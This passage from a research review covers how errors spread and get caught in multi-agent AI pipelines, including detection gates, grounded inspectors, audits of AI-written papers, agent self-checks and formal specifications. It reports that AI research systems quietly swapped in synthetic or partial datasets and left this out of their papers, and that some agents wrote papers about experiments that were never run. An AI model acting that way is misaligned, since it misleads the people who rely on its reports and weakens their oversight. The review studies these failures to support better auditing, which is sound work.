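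The reference values are also the least realistic part of the financial experiment. In the detection tests, the matcher could consult the expert answers and the Researcher's original, unaltered output, neither of which a deployed system has. A deployed system might have the filings, but these often run to more than a hundred pages, and it would have to find the right line for the right company, year and unit before it could compare anything.

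Even then, a simple number search would miss some common mistakes. If the Researcher copied the previous year's costs, the number would appear in the filing but still be the wrong answer to the question. The random shifts in the experiment would seldom produce such an error. Singh and Pawar also didn't test shifts below 5%, which they expect the gates to catch less often.

The gates compared each output with reference values from outside the chain, so they weren't doing local review. Their success supports comparing material with its source early, but it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch errors by comparing the Analyst's work only with the Researcher's note.

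### The product formula

Singh and Pawar also propose a mathematical model of how errors survive. They treat an error as moving through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. They assume a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state and not on how the error got there. At each handoff *k*, the error has an escape probability *s*ₖ, which is one minus the share of errors that the gate detected. For a chain of *n* agents,

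P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁

The three gates detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Their product is

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

If the gates missed errors independently, the product of their miss rates would be the share of errors that got past every gate. That product predicts that the gates together would catch 89.4% of errors and miss 10.6%. Singh and Pawar report that the gates caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped them all, more than twice the predicted share. However, they compare the prediction with the measured survival of 16.2%, which is a different quantity, and attribute the difference to numbers that the gates failed to match because agents had reformatted them.

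The prediction fails at the later gates. Gate one caught 261 errors and missed 85. If gate two had caught 51.7% of those 85, it would have found 44, but gates two and three together found five. Gate one had already flagged almost everything else they flagged. This is expected because the three gates are copies of the same program. If the program can't match a number's format at the first handoff, it probably can't match it at the second either. A later gate that worked differently might have found more of the errors that gate one missed.

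The escape probability of 89.3% at the last handoff is also misleading because it counts all 346 original errors, including those that had already disappeared. Singh and Pawar read it as a sign that narrative makes errors nearly unrecoverable, but only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still in the Writer's text when gate three ran. Gate three flagged 10.7% of the original total, which is more than two-fifths of the errors that were left. Its low yield is a reason not to run a third copy of the same gate, but the matcher's 67.1% in the first experiment suggests that a final check would catch more than one error in ten in a chain without earlier gates.

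An error can also disappear because a later stage omits it, which the formula doesn't account for. The gates missed 80 errors, but only 56 reached the final reports, so at least 24 disappeared some other way. In a pipeline with no gates, every escape probability is 1, so the formula predicts that every error survives, but the measured survival rate was 60.7%. The advice to check early doesn't depend on the formula, and a later section covers where to place checks.

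### Chains in which errors shrink

Some chains correct early mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models write in turn about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written. In chains of three, an error score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 for the first model's text to 0.272 for the third's. The researchers also followed individual claims from one text to the next, and classed 35.2% as corrected, 7.3% as amplified errors and 11.4% as deleted. Some of the improvement therefore came from deleting claims, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

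The main experiment can't show whether the error score fell because of review or because of the choice of models. GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, since Llama's average score matches the score for third position to six decimal places. In another test, which changed the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 in a chain that ended with Llama to 0.338 in one that ended with GPT-5.3. Even 0.338 is lower than GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 when it wrote first, which suggests that having earlier drafts helped somewhat.

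These questions also tested general knowledge. A model may have learned enough about photosynthesis in training to recognize a false statement about it, but it is much less likely to have learned how many patients had complications in one trial.

### Repeating an error and reporting it

Measuring how errors spread requires distinguishing an agent that adopts a false statement from one that points it out. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdraws an earlier claim because a model judge failed to make this distinction.

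In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip together, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received everything the others wrote. A judge compared their outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that conflicted with one. Sharing messages raised the average share of flagged facts from 28.9% to 55.4%, which suggests that the booking agent's error spread to the other agents.

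If the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, it has caught the error, yet the judge counts the sentence as another instance of it. Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel 1,832 saved outputs to separate false values an agent asserted itself from those it attributed to someone else. When both kinds counted as errors, sharing messages raised the error rate by 20.0 percentage points, roughly in line with the original result. When only assertions counted, sharing messages lowered the rate by 2.1 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

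In the condition with shared messages, the planner and the advisor produced 50 of the relabeled outputs, and none of the 50 adopted the wrong destination. In 49 of them, most of the judges agreed that the agent had reported the wrong destination as another agent's claim or record. The remaining output gave the correct destination.

Those 50 outputs come from only ten trials, and no person has yet checked the labels, although Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for human checking. Agents built on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, did adopt the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. The results of new trials in November 2026, with 40 in each condition, depended on how the judges' votes were combined. Sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points if two judges had to agree, and raised it by 1.6 points if one was enough. Some errors may therefore spread, but the effect is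 far smaller than the original 26.5 points. These agents also had a better chance of noticing the conflict than the later stages of a strict pipeline would, because they could compare the booking agent's claim with their own instructions.

Singh and Pawar measure survival by searching the text for the planted number. This avoids relying on a model's judgment, but it can't distinguish using the number from mentioning it either. A report that warned readers against an erroneous $71.2 billion would count as a surviving error. This is probably rare without gates, since the later agents have no way to know the number is wrong. The opposite mistake is probably more common. If the Writer leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise and the "headwinds", the search finds nothing and the error counts as gone, although the report's conclusion still rests on it.

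## What a reviewer gains from the original task, the code and the data

Rodrigues's travel agents could check a false claim against their own instructions, but the later stages of a strict pipeline have nothing comparable. To measure how much difference this makes, Bu and colleagues planted a fault in a pipeline's first stage and showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, keeping everything else the same.

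### Showing later stages the problem

The pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. A program creates the fault by adding a bogus intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output. Bu and colleagues ran 120 problems through the pipeline with each of four models. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a version of the grade-school collection GSM8K with larger numbers. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and ran without the extended reasoning that some models write before answering.

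The table shows the share of problems each model solved. "Shown" means all three later stages received the problem. "Direct call" means the model answered the problem without a pipeline.

| Model | Hidden, no fault | Hidden, fault | Shown, fault | Shown, no fault | Direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
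| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

With the problem hidden, the fault cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 20.8%. Showing the model the problem raised its accuracy to 60.0% despite the fault, a gain of 39.2 percentage points. Across the four models, the gain ranged from 23.3 to 39.2 points. Llama is a weak test of recovery because it solved so few problems to begin with that the fault caused no statistically detectable drop in its accuracy.

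Bu and colleagues explain these results by *re-derivability*, meaning how much a stage can rebuild of what it needs from the original problem. Suppose a problem describes a shop that sells 4,200 boxes at $3 each, and the first stage reports revenue of $9,000. A later stage that sees only that figure has to use it, while one that sees the problem can multiply again and get $12,600. In the trial example, the analyst stage could rebuild the complication rate only from the trial report, not from the hospital group's request.

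A longer prompt might have helped for reasons unrelated to its content, so the researchers also replaced the words of the problem with blanks. When they blanked every word, accuracy under the fault stayed within two points of its level with the problem hidden, on all four models. They then uncovered a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the words. Each model's accuracy rose at every step, except for one step where Llama's didn't change. The improvement evidently came from the facts in the problem rather than the length of the prompt.

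Showing the original problem to the stage right after the fault helped most. On Qwen3-14B, showing it to that stage alone raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 918. Showing it to the next stage as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and adding it to the last stage changed nothing. Bu and colleagues conclude that there is no benefit in showing the problem to stages after the first, but they measure accuracy with the fault as a share of accuracy without it. Showing it to the second stage also raised fault-free accuracy, from 70.0% to 86.7%, so the share fell although both accuracies improved. A developer who wants correct answers would still show the problem to both stages.

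### A blind inspector and a grounded one

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the work and can change the answer. They compared a grounded inspector, which saw the original problem, with a blind one, which didn't. They then ran the blind inspector on a pipeline with no fault.

| Model | Lead of the grounded inspector over the blind one, with a fault | Effect of adding the blind inspector, no fault |
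|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8 points | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Phi-4 | 60.8 points | −19.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 points | −13.3 points |

On the two Qwen models, the blind inspector failed to rescue a single one of the 120 problems from the fault. On Phi-4 and Llama it damaged a pipeline that had nothing wrong with it. A plausible explanation is that an agent with orders to find mistakes, and nothing to check them against, will sometimes "correct" a right answer. (The small gain on Qwen3-8B could easily be chance.)

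According to Bu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that an inspector recovered most of the accuracy lost to faulty agents. But that inspector received the chat history, which made it a grounded reviewer, and the study did not vary what the inspector could see. In light of the comparison above, the benefit may have come less from having an inspector than from letting it see the problem.

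When Bu and colleagues passed on the full transcript but left out the problem, the first stage's fault carried through to every later stage, even though each stage had more to work with. Showing the later stages the problem still raised accuracy on all four models. Once they had the problem, adding the transcript changed accuracy by at most 3.3 points on three models and lowered it by 7.5 points on Llama.

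A transcript that preserved source files as well as messages might do better. Widely used software for building such systems also passes on more information than the strict pipeline does. AutoGen's group chat, for example, includes the task along with the messages, so an early fault should do less damage in a typical product than these figures suggest.

### Recovery or a second attempt

An inspector that has the whole problem may just solve it itself. With the fault in place and a grounded inspector, the Qwen3-14B pipeline solved about 82% of the problems, compared with 83% for one direct call. On Phi-4 the figures were 79% and 78%. Bu and colleagues call the repair that works "the single call in disguise." Even without a fault, the strict pipeline did worse than a direct call on three of the four models. On the fourth, Phi-4, its small lead could be chance.

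They also tested whether stages that saw the problem were still using the previous stage's message, by replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy rose by 24.2 points on Phi-4, so its later stages would have done better to ignore the message and start again. Accuracy fell by 19.2 points on Qwen3-14B, which suggests that the faulty message still contained something useful to the model. The other two models showed no detectable change.

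Working out the answer independently can be an excellent check, because if the reviewer gets a different one, somebody has made a mistake. But the reviewer must be able to redo the work, which takes little effort for a school problem and a lot for a report that draws on several hundred pages of filings. And where one model call can do the entire job, a developer has little reason to build the pipeline.

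Some of the gain is also unrelated to the fault. Showing the problem raised Qwen3-14B's score by 30 points without the fault and 39.2 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary handoffs in this pipeline were already losing facts, which the problem restored. The result is cleaner in a three-stage version, which solved 85% of the problems on Qwen3-14B without the fault. Showing it the problem didn't change that score, but added 43.3 points under the fault.

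The exact numbers probably won't transfer to the much larger models that companies now use. The experiment tested one type of fault, in one place, on 120 problems with checkable answers. In six other families of reasoning tasks, accuracy on those that required tracking a changing situation collapsed under the fault and recovered when the inspector had the problem, while accuracy on yes-or-no tasks barely changed. The researchers fixed their statistical plan only after seeing the main accuracy figures, and they label the inspector comparison exploratory. Still, the differences between inspectors are very large for samples of this size, and they have a simple explanation. Even a stronger blind inspector couldn't recover a fact that the message leaves out, though it might notice that the bogus step doesn't fit the rest.

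### What AI-written papers leave out

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the task behind a research paper doesn't give a reviewer everything needed to check the result. It doesn't show which data the researchers used or how many experiments they ran before finding one worth reporting. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research by themselves, from hypothesis to finished manuscript. In 2025, a workshop at a leading machine learning conference accepted a paper written by The AI Scientist v2.

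The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on results they had memorized. Each example is a sequence of colored shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. The rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Each system had to develop a program that learned to apply the rule, then test the program and write up the results.

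To detect systems that looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling either system. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels and score about 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers.

Neither system clearly peeked, but some scores passed the limit because the system had changed the data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes 20 of these runs for each system. In five of them, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, although it had instructions for loading the real one. It reported accuracies of 80.3%, 97.5% and, in three runs, 100%. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another. In its logs, it gave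 faster training or prototyping as the reason, but it didn't mention the change in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 also left such changes out of some of its papers.

A reviewer who reads only the manuscript is in much the same position as the blind reviewer of the trial report. The write-up describes the intended dataset, the table gives 100%, and the conclusion follows from both. A reviewer who opened the code would find a line that creates new examples instead of loading the provided ones.

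The choice of which result to publish is even harder to see from outside, because the finished paper reports only the chosen experiment and not how many others were run. Both systems use a language model to pick the most promising of several experiments, and give it the test scores. Test scores should not influence that choice, because the highest score among many attempts is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores alone. Before the change, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results, but afterwards it chose that one 49% of the time.

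Other choices can't be detected from any single paper. Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 test datasets, and in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever they were. A reader of one paper sees the four datasets but not the list they were chosen from.

Incorrect numbers are common too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an earlier AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues, in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numerical results. AI reviewers that read only the manuscript may prefer such papers. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) checked papers by their own research system and found more invented numbers and claims in papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher than the ones the team had selected.

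Human authors can also describe a method that differs from the one in their code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects mismatches between scientific papers and their code, partly from reports that users had posted on the software site GitHub and partly from published attempts to reproduce results. Automation produces more papers, and often nobody remembers what happened in the experiments behind them.

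### Auditing a paper with its logs and code

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor, a language model with written rules for recognizing five kinds of flaw: undisclosed changes to the data, badly chosen test datasets, leaks of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and picking results by their test scores. For each kind, half of the research projects they tested it on had the flaw, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

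The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper and a description of the research task, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the complete logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its accusations that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81. The improvement came from the logs and code, since the auditor had the task description in both conditions. The task alone was enough for a large recovery in Bu and colleagues' experiment, but it was nearly useless here because it didn't show what the system had done.

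The accuracy and F1 score together imply that the auditor with full records found nearly 80% of the flaws and accused roughly 16% of the clean projects. That second figure would cause trouble in practice, because most collections of papers aren't half flawed. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, an auditor with those rates would correctly flag 79 of them and wrongly flag 144 others. About two accusations in three would be false, and somebody would have to look into each one. (The 2025 version had a false alarm rate of 30.0% with the logs and code, and an overall accuracy of 74.0%. It didn't test for undisclosed changes to the data, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

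The size of the improvement also depends on how the researchers made the test. Metric misuse and leaks of test data were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them. For leaks, they added the test data to the training data in the code and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, no one could have detected the leak from the paper alone. The flaws that occurred naturally are a fairer test. In the 2025 version, access to the records raised accuracy by 34.5 points for planted leaks and 24.5 points for planted metric misuse, but only by 15 to 16.5 points for the natural flaws, which were poor choices of dataset and picking results by test score. Those smaller gains are useful, but the auditor was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

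This auditor also didn't have to work out what to look for, because it had a separate set of rules for each flaw. Luo and colleagues warn that it isn't a general-purpose auditor of science. It might miss a flaw that no rule covers, and it can't find one that left no trace in the logs or code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper by an autonomous system. The results support this, but the records come from the system being audited, and a later section considers how much they can prove.

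It can also be hard to tell whether a flag is a false alarm. In a test on general programming code, described in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 20 pieces of code that had counted as correct. The researchers took inputs from the auditor's findings and compared the flagged code's results with those of a reference program. The results differed in two cases and matched in nine. The findings yielded no valid input for the other nine, so even running the code settled only about half of the cases. In a separate study of scientific code, a reading of 20 of the auditor's flags on correct code found real differences between the code and its description, contradictions in the instructions, and tests too weak to tell outputs apart. The study didn't establish which of those flags pointed to defects.

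A reviewer's skill matters as well as access to the original material. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assessing whether findings in quantitative social science can be reproduced, which generally requires a paper's data and code. The teams led by AI did worst, and people who worked with AI did no better than people without it. Models have improved since then, so the ranking may have changed, but the results suggest that two reviewers with the same kind of material can differ a good deal in what they find.

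### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Luo and colleagues' auditor read the logs because it had instructions to look for a particular flaw in them. Agents in the middle of a job usually have no such instructions. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied suggest that these agents often miss or ignore evidence they already have.

In 68 runs (72%), the records contradicted the fatal mistake before the end. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. These two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the mistake occurred.

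Explicit warnings didn't help much either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged something as wrong in 29 runs. In 14 others, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by asking someone to verify a claim, but nobody checked. This fits the earlier mathematics experiments, in which models that could see the original mistake still missed most of the errors that followed from it.

In ten runs, a minority of the total, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. A verifier on such a team could confirm that the answer was correct for the task the team was given, but it would have needed the user's original request to notice that the task was wrong.

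The material a verifier needed also varied from run to run. Wang and colleagues identified 44 runs in which agents had checked something and wrongly approved it. The original mistake was a poor decision in 16 of these runs, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty brief in two. The verifier has to look for a source to catch an invented fact, reopen the page to catch a misread web page, and have the original task to catch a corrupted handoff. A verifier given only one of these will catch some of the failures and miss others.

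Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs. This is an informed guess, because nobody reran the systems with such a judge. Bu and colleagues did run their inspectors, but on problems so short that they could hardly overlook the relevant facts. No one has yet tested whether a grounded reviewer would do as well with a long record.

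The 88% figure needs some care because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, one instance per run, and no person has yet checked a sample of its work. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of that mark in 59% of them, which gives its annotations some outside support. But Claude annotated the runs with their failure already known. A line that looks like an obvious contradiction in hindsight may have looked like a minor detail to an agent with hundreds of other lines in its context window.

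Because the sample excludes successful runs, the study shows only that agents ignored evidence in most of the failures where it was available, not that they ignore 88% of the evidence they receive. In some cases they may also have run out of time. One of the systems, Magentic-One, ended 16 of its 29 runs with an answer that no agent had written. In many of its failures, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then produced an answer by itself.

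Even with those allowances, the study shows that access is often necessary for a good review but not sufficient. The blind inspectors on the Qwen models changed nothing because they hadn't been given the problem, whereas most of these agents had the evidence and went ahead anyway. Reviewers of finished papers can also disregard evidence they have. In Liu and colleagues' BadScientist experiment, agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run. AI review systems accepted as many as 82% of them, and some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Logs and code might have strengthened those concerns, but the reviewers had already found a reason to reject the paper and hadn't acted on it.

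## Tests and proofs checked against specifications an AI wrote

Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq take a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accept the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. They check every line, whereas a person reviewing a long log may overlook the one that matters. The final result in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude's proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and nobody has to read them to know that the proof is valid.

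The checker tests the proof extremely strictly against the formal statement, but it has no access to what someone meant by that statement. If the statement mistranslates the original question, the checker can do its job correctly and still miss the error, like the reviewer who correctly multiplied 20,000 by 0.8%. A mathematician can compare the formal statement of Fermat's theorem with the original by eye. But a *specification*, which describes what a program should do, can be much longer, and an AI often writes it.

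### What a valid proof can leave open

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts waiting times from shortest to longest. A model writes a specification requiring that, for any two positions in the output, the earlier value be no greater than the later one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The checker will correctly accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

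Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out the empty list but still allows a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which loses a patient. The specification also has to require that each value appear as many times in the output as in the input.

A theorem can also be valid because its assumptions contradict each other. "If a whole number is greater than 5 and less than 3, it equals 100" is a valid theorem because no number meets both conditions, so none can be a counterexample. The conflict is obvious here, but in a long theorem it may be hidden in the definitions. If a theorem about a scheduling program assumes that a ward always has at least four nurses and never more than three, a model can prove any claim about the schedule. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for one example that meets all the assumptions.

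Translating mathematics into Lean can introduce errors because Lean defines some operations differently. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A model that copies a formula symbol by symbol may therefore produce a statement that differs from the original for some numbers. Lean won't report an error, because the new statement is well formed.

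### How often models write the wrong specification

Researchers can count such mistakes more easily for programs than for mathematics. They can run a program's specification on particular inputs and outputs, whereas a theorem about all numbers often has no comparable test.

In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a sound and complete specification for 51.0% of the tasks, with one attempt at each. In one faulty specification, for a task involving a list of numbers and a count, k, the model required k to be smaller than the number of distinct values in the list, although k could also equal it. A proof based on this specification would not cover the case where the two are equal. The researchers caught the mistake by testing that case.

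Newer models do much better. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, describes a 2026 evaluation of Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but its specifications for only 81.3% passed the benchmark's own scoring, which compares each one with a reference version. Some of the difference may come from flaws in the reference versions or the scoring.

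A high pass rate from a verifier can also mean that the specification required very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An "ensures" clause in Dafny states what code guarantees when it finishes. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results.

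Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no ensures clause. The verifier had checked other properties of these programs, such as whether they would terminate, but it had no general statement about the right answer to prove. Only 1.9% of accepted programs had a clause that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the other 98.1% empty, since a clause can state a requirement directly without referring to another document. The code itself wasn't bad either, as 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The model may have imitated an example in the pipeline's prompt that had no ensures clause. But a customer who took "99.1% verified" to mean "99.1% proved correct" would be badly mistaken.

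In the same researchers' own pipeline, one agent writes specifications and every verified component must refer to one. Some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. The paper illustrates how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Weak specifications could explain the failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the software that translates Dafny into the final programming language.

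A method called Post2Exe examines the specification more directly. It turns the specification's requirements for the output into a small program, then runs that program on outputs already known to be right or wrong. A good specification accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed a set of checks that included Post2Exe. The other programs' specifications may have been too weak or too narrow for the proof to establish that the programs would always work.

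### Tests that record what the code does

Most software teams rely on tests instead of proofs. A test runs the code on an input and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its programmer has written "more than $50". A model that derives tests from this code may record the $5 delivery charge that the code adds to a $50 order as the expected value. The test passes, and it will fail as soon as someone fixes the bug.

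Programmers sometimes want tests like this when they reorganize old code, because they need to know whether its behavior has changed, even if some of that behavior was wrong. But to find out whether the shop charges the right amount, the tester needs the delivery policy.

Even if an agent has the policy, it may misread it and then write both the code and the tests from that misreading. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that their finished work was wrong.

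They also had ten models review finished code. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Every wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same agent wrote for the same request. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The reviewers' tests passed the correct version and failed the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. Some models accepted nearly everything, while stricter ones rejected about half of the correct code.

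### Agents that check their own work

Agents usually try to check their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.1. Model judges identified the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the run up to that point, graded the solution with the benchmark's official evaluator, and compared that grade with the result of the agent's own check.

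The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of the runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Averaged across the ten agents, 51.52% of the solutions that passed their check were correct. This figure covers first complete solutions before any repair, so it isn't the agents' final success rate.

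When the checks reported no error, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time, but that figure depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. The checks passed 90.25% of the correct solutions and just under 39% of the wrong ones. If 310 of 1,000 first solutions were correct, about 280 of those would pass, along with about 266 of the 690 wrong ones, so a solution that passed would have a 51% chance of being correct. If 800 were correct, about 722 correct solutions and 77 wrong ones would pass, and the chance would be 90%. A developer who wants to apply the result to another product first needs to know how often that product's first solutions are correct.

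The checks were also useful. Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. In an example from the paper, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When it tried the script on a realistic address, it got an error because its code had confused the server's address with the database's name. The evidence of the mistake came from the database software, so the agent didn't have to predict the right result itself.

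### Building on an unnoticed mistake

In their main experiment, published in November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta tested what happens when agents keep working after such a mistake. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made. An agent receives each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous one. Hidden tests from the developers grade the result, but the agent never learns the grade.

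The ten agents completed about 95% of individual requests and an average of 51% of the chains. A chain counted as complete if the code passed every hidden test after the last request. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (66.7%), and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the fewest (39.2%).

The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that mistakes spread. If 20 independent requests each had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time. The agents completed about 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, which is close to that 36%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent had repaired the damage by the end.

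Better evidence comes from the request that follows a mistake. Agents failed these requests on average 18 percentage points more often than requests that followed correct work, counting only failures of the new request's own tests and not inherited ones. Part of the gap arose because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' code instead of their own faulty code. Who wrote the code mattered little, since agents building on their own code that had passed the hidden tests did only about one point worse than when building on the developers' code.

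The researchers then sent the agents a bare "verification failed" message after each failed request and allowed one round of repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The share of failed requests that agents repaired after this message is given as a tenth to a third in the paper's introduction, but as a third to a half in its later discussion. Counted by individual test, agents repaired 28% to 60% of new failures after one message, compared with 8% to 30% without it. A repaired mistake no longer made the next request more likely to fail.

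Restarting the agents on the same code without the message didn't help, so they evidently needed to know that something was wrong. More specific feedback helped more. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details.

Repairs also did some harm, since the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left it working. That is much better than in the arithmetic pipelines, where a blind inspector sometimes damaged correct answers, perhaps because a coding agent can run the program again before changing it.

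Language models also wrote the requests, based on the developers' tests, so an agent may sometimes have failed because the request left out something the tests required. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring models from three different families to accept the wording of every request. They also had two models attempt the requests without seeing the tests, and between them the two solved 78%. No person has reviewed the requests yet.

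### Short specifications and long proofs

Exact checkers are still worth using because they greatly reduce what people have to read. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq to verify xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. The general theorem at the top depends on 795 definitions, which take up 6,660 lines, about 0.5% of the total. A reviewer also has to trust some outside material, including a formal model of the processor, but can leave most of the agents' work to the checker.

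Formal proofs also have an advantage over chains of reports, where a mistake in the middle can reach the end unnoticed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) divides the checking of encryption software between people and Lean. People must carefully review and test the formal version of each published standard, but they don't have to trust the intermediate specifications, because Lean checks how those fit together. If an agent writes a bad intermediate specification, either the final proof fails or the theorem still holds.

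The largest recent example is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test uses a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the library.

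According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

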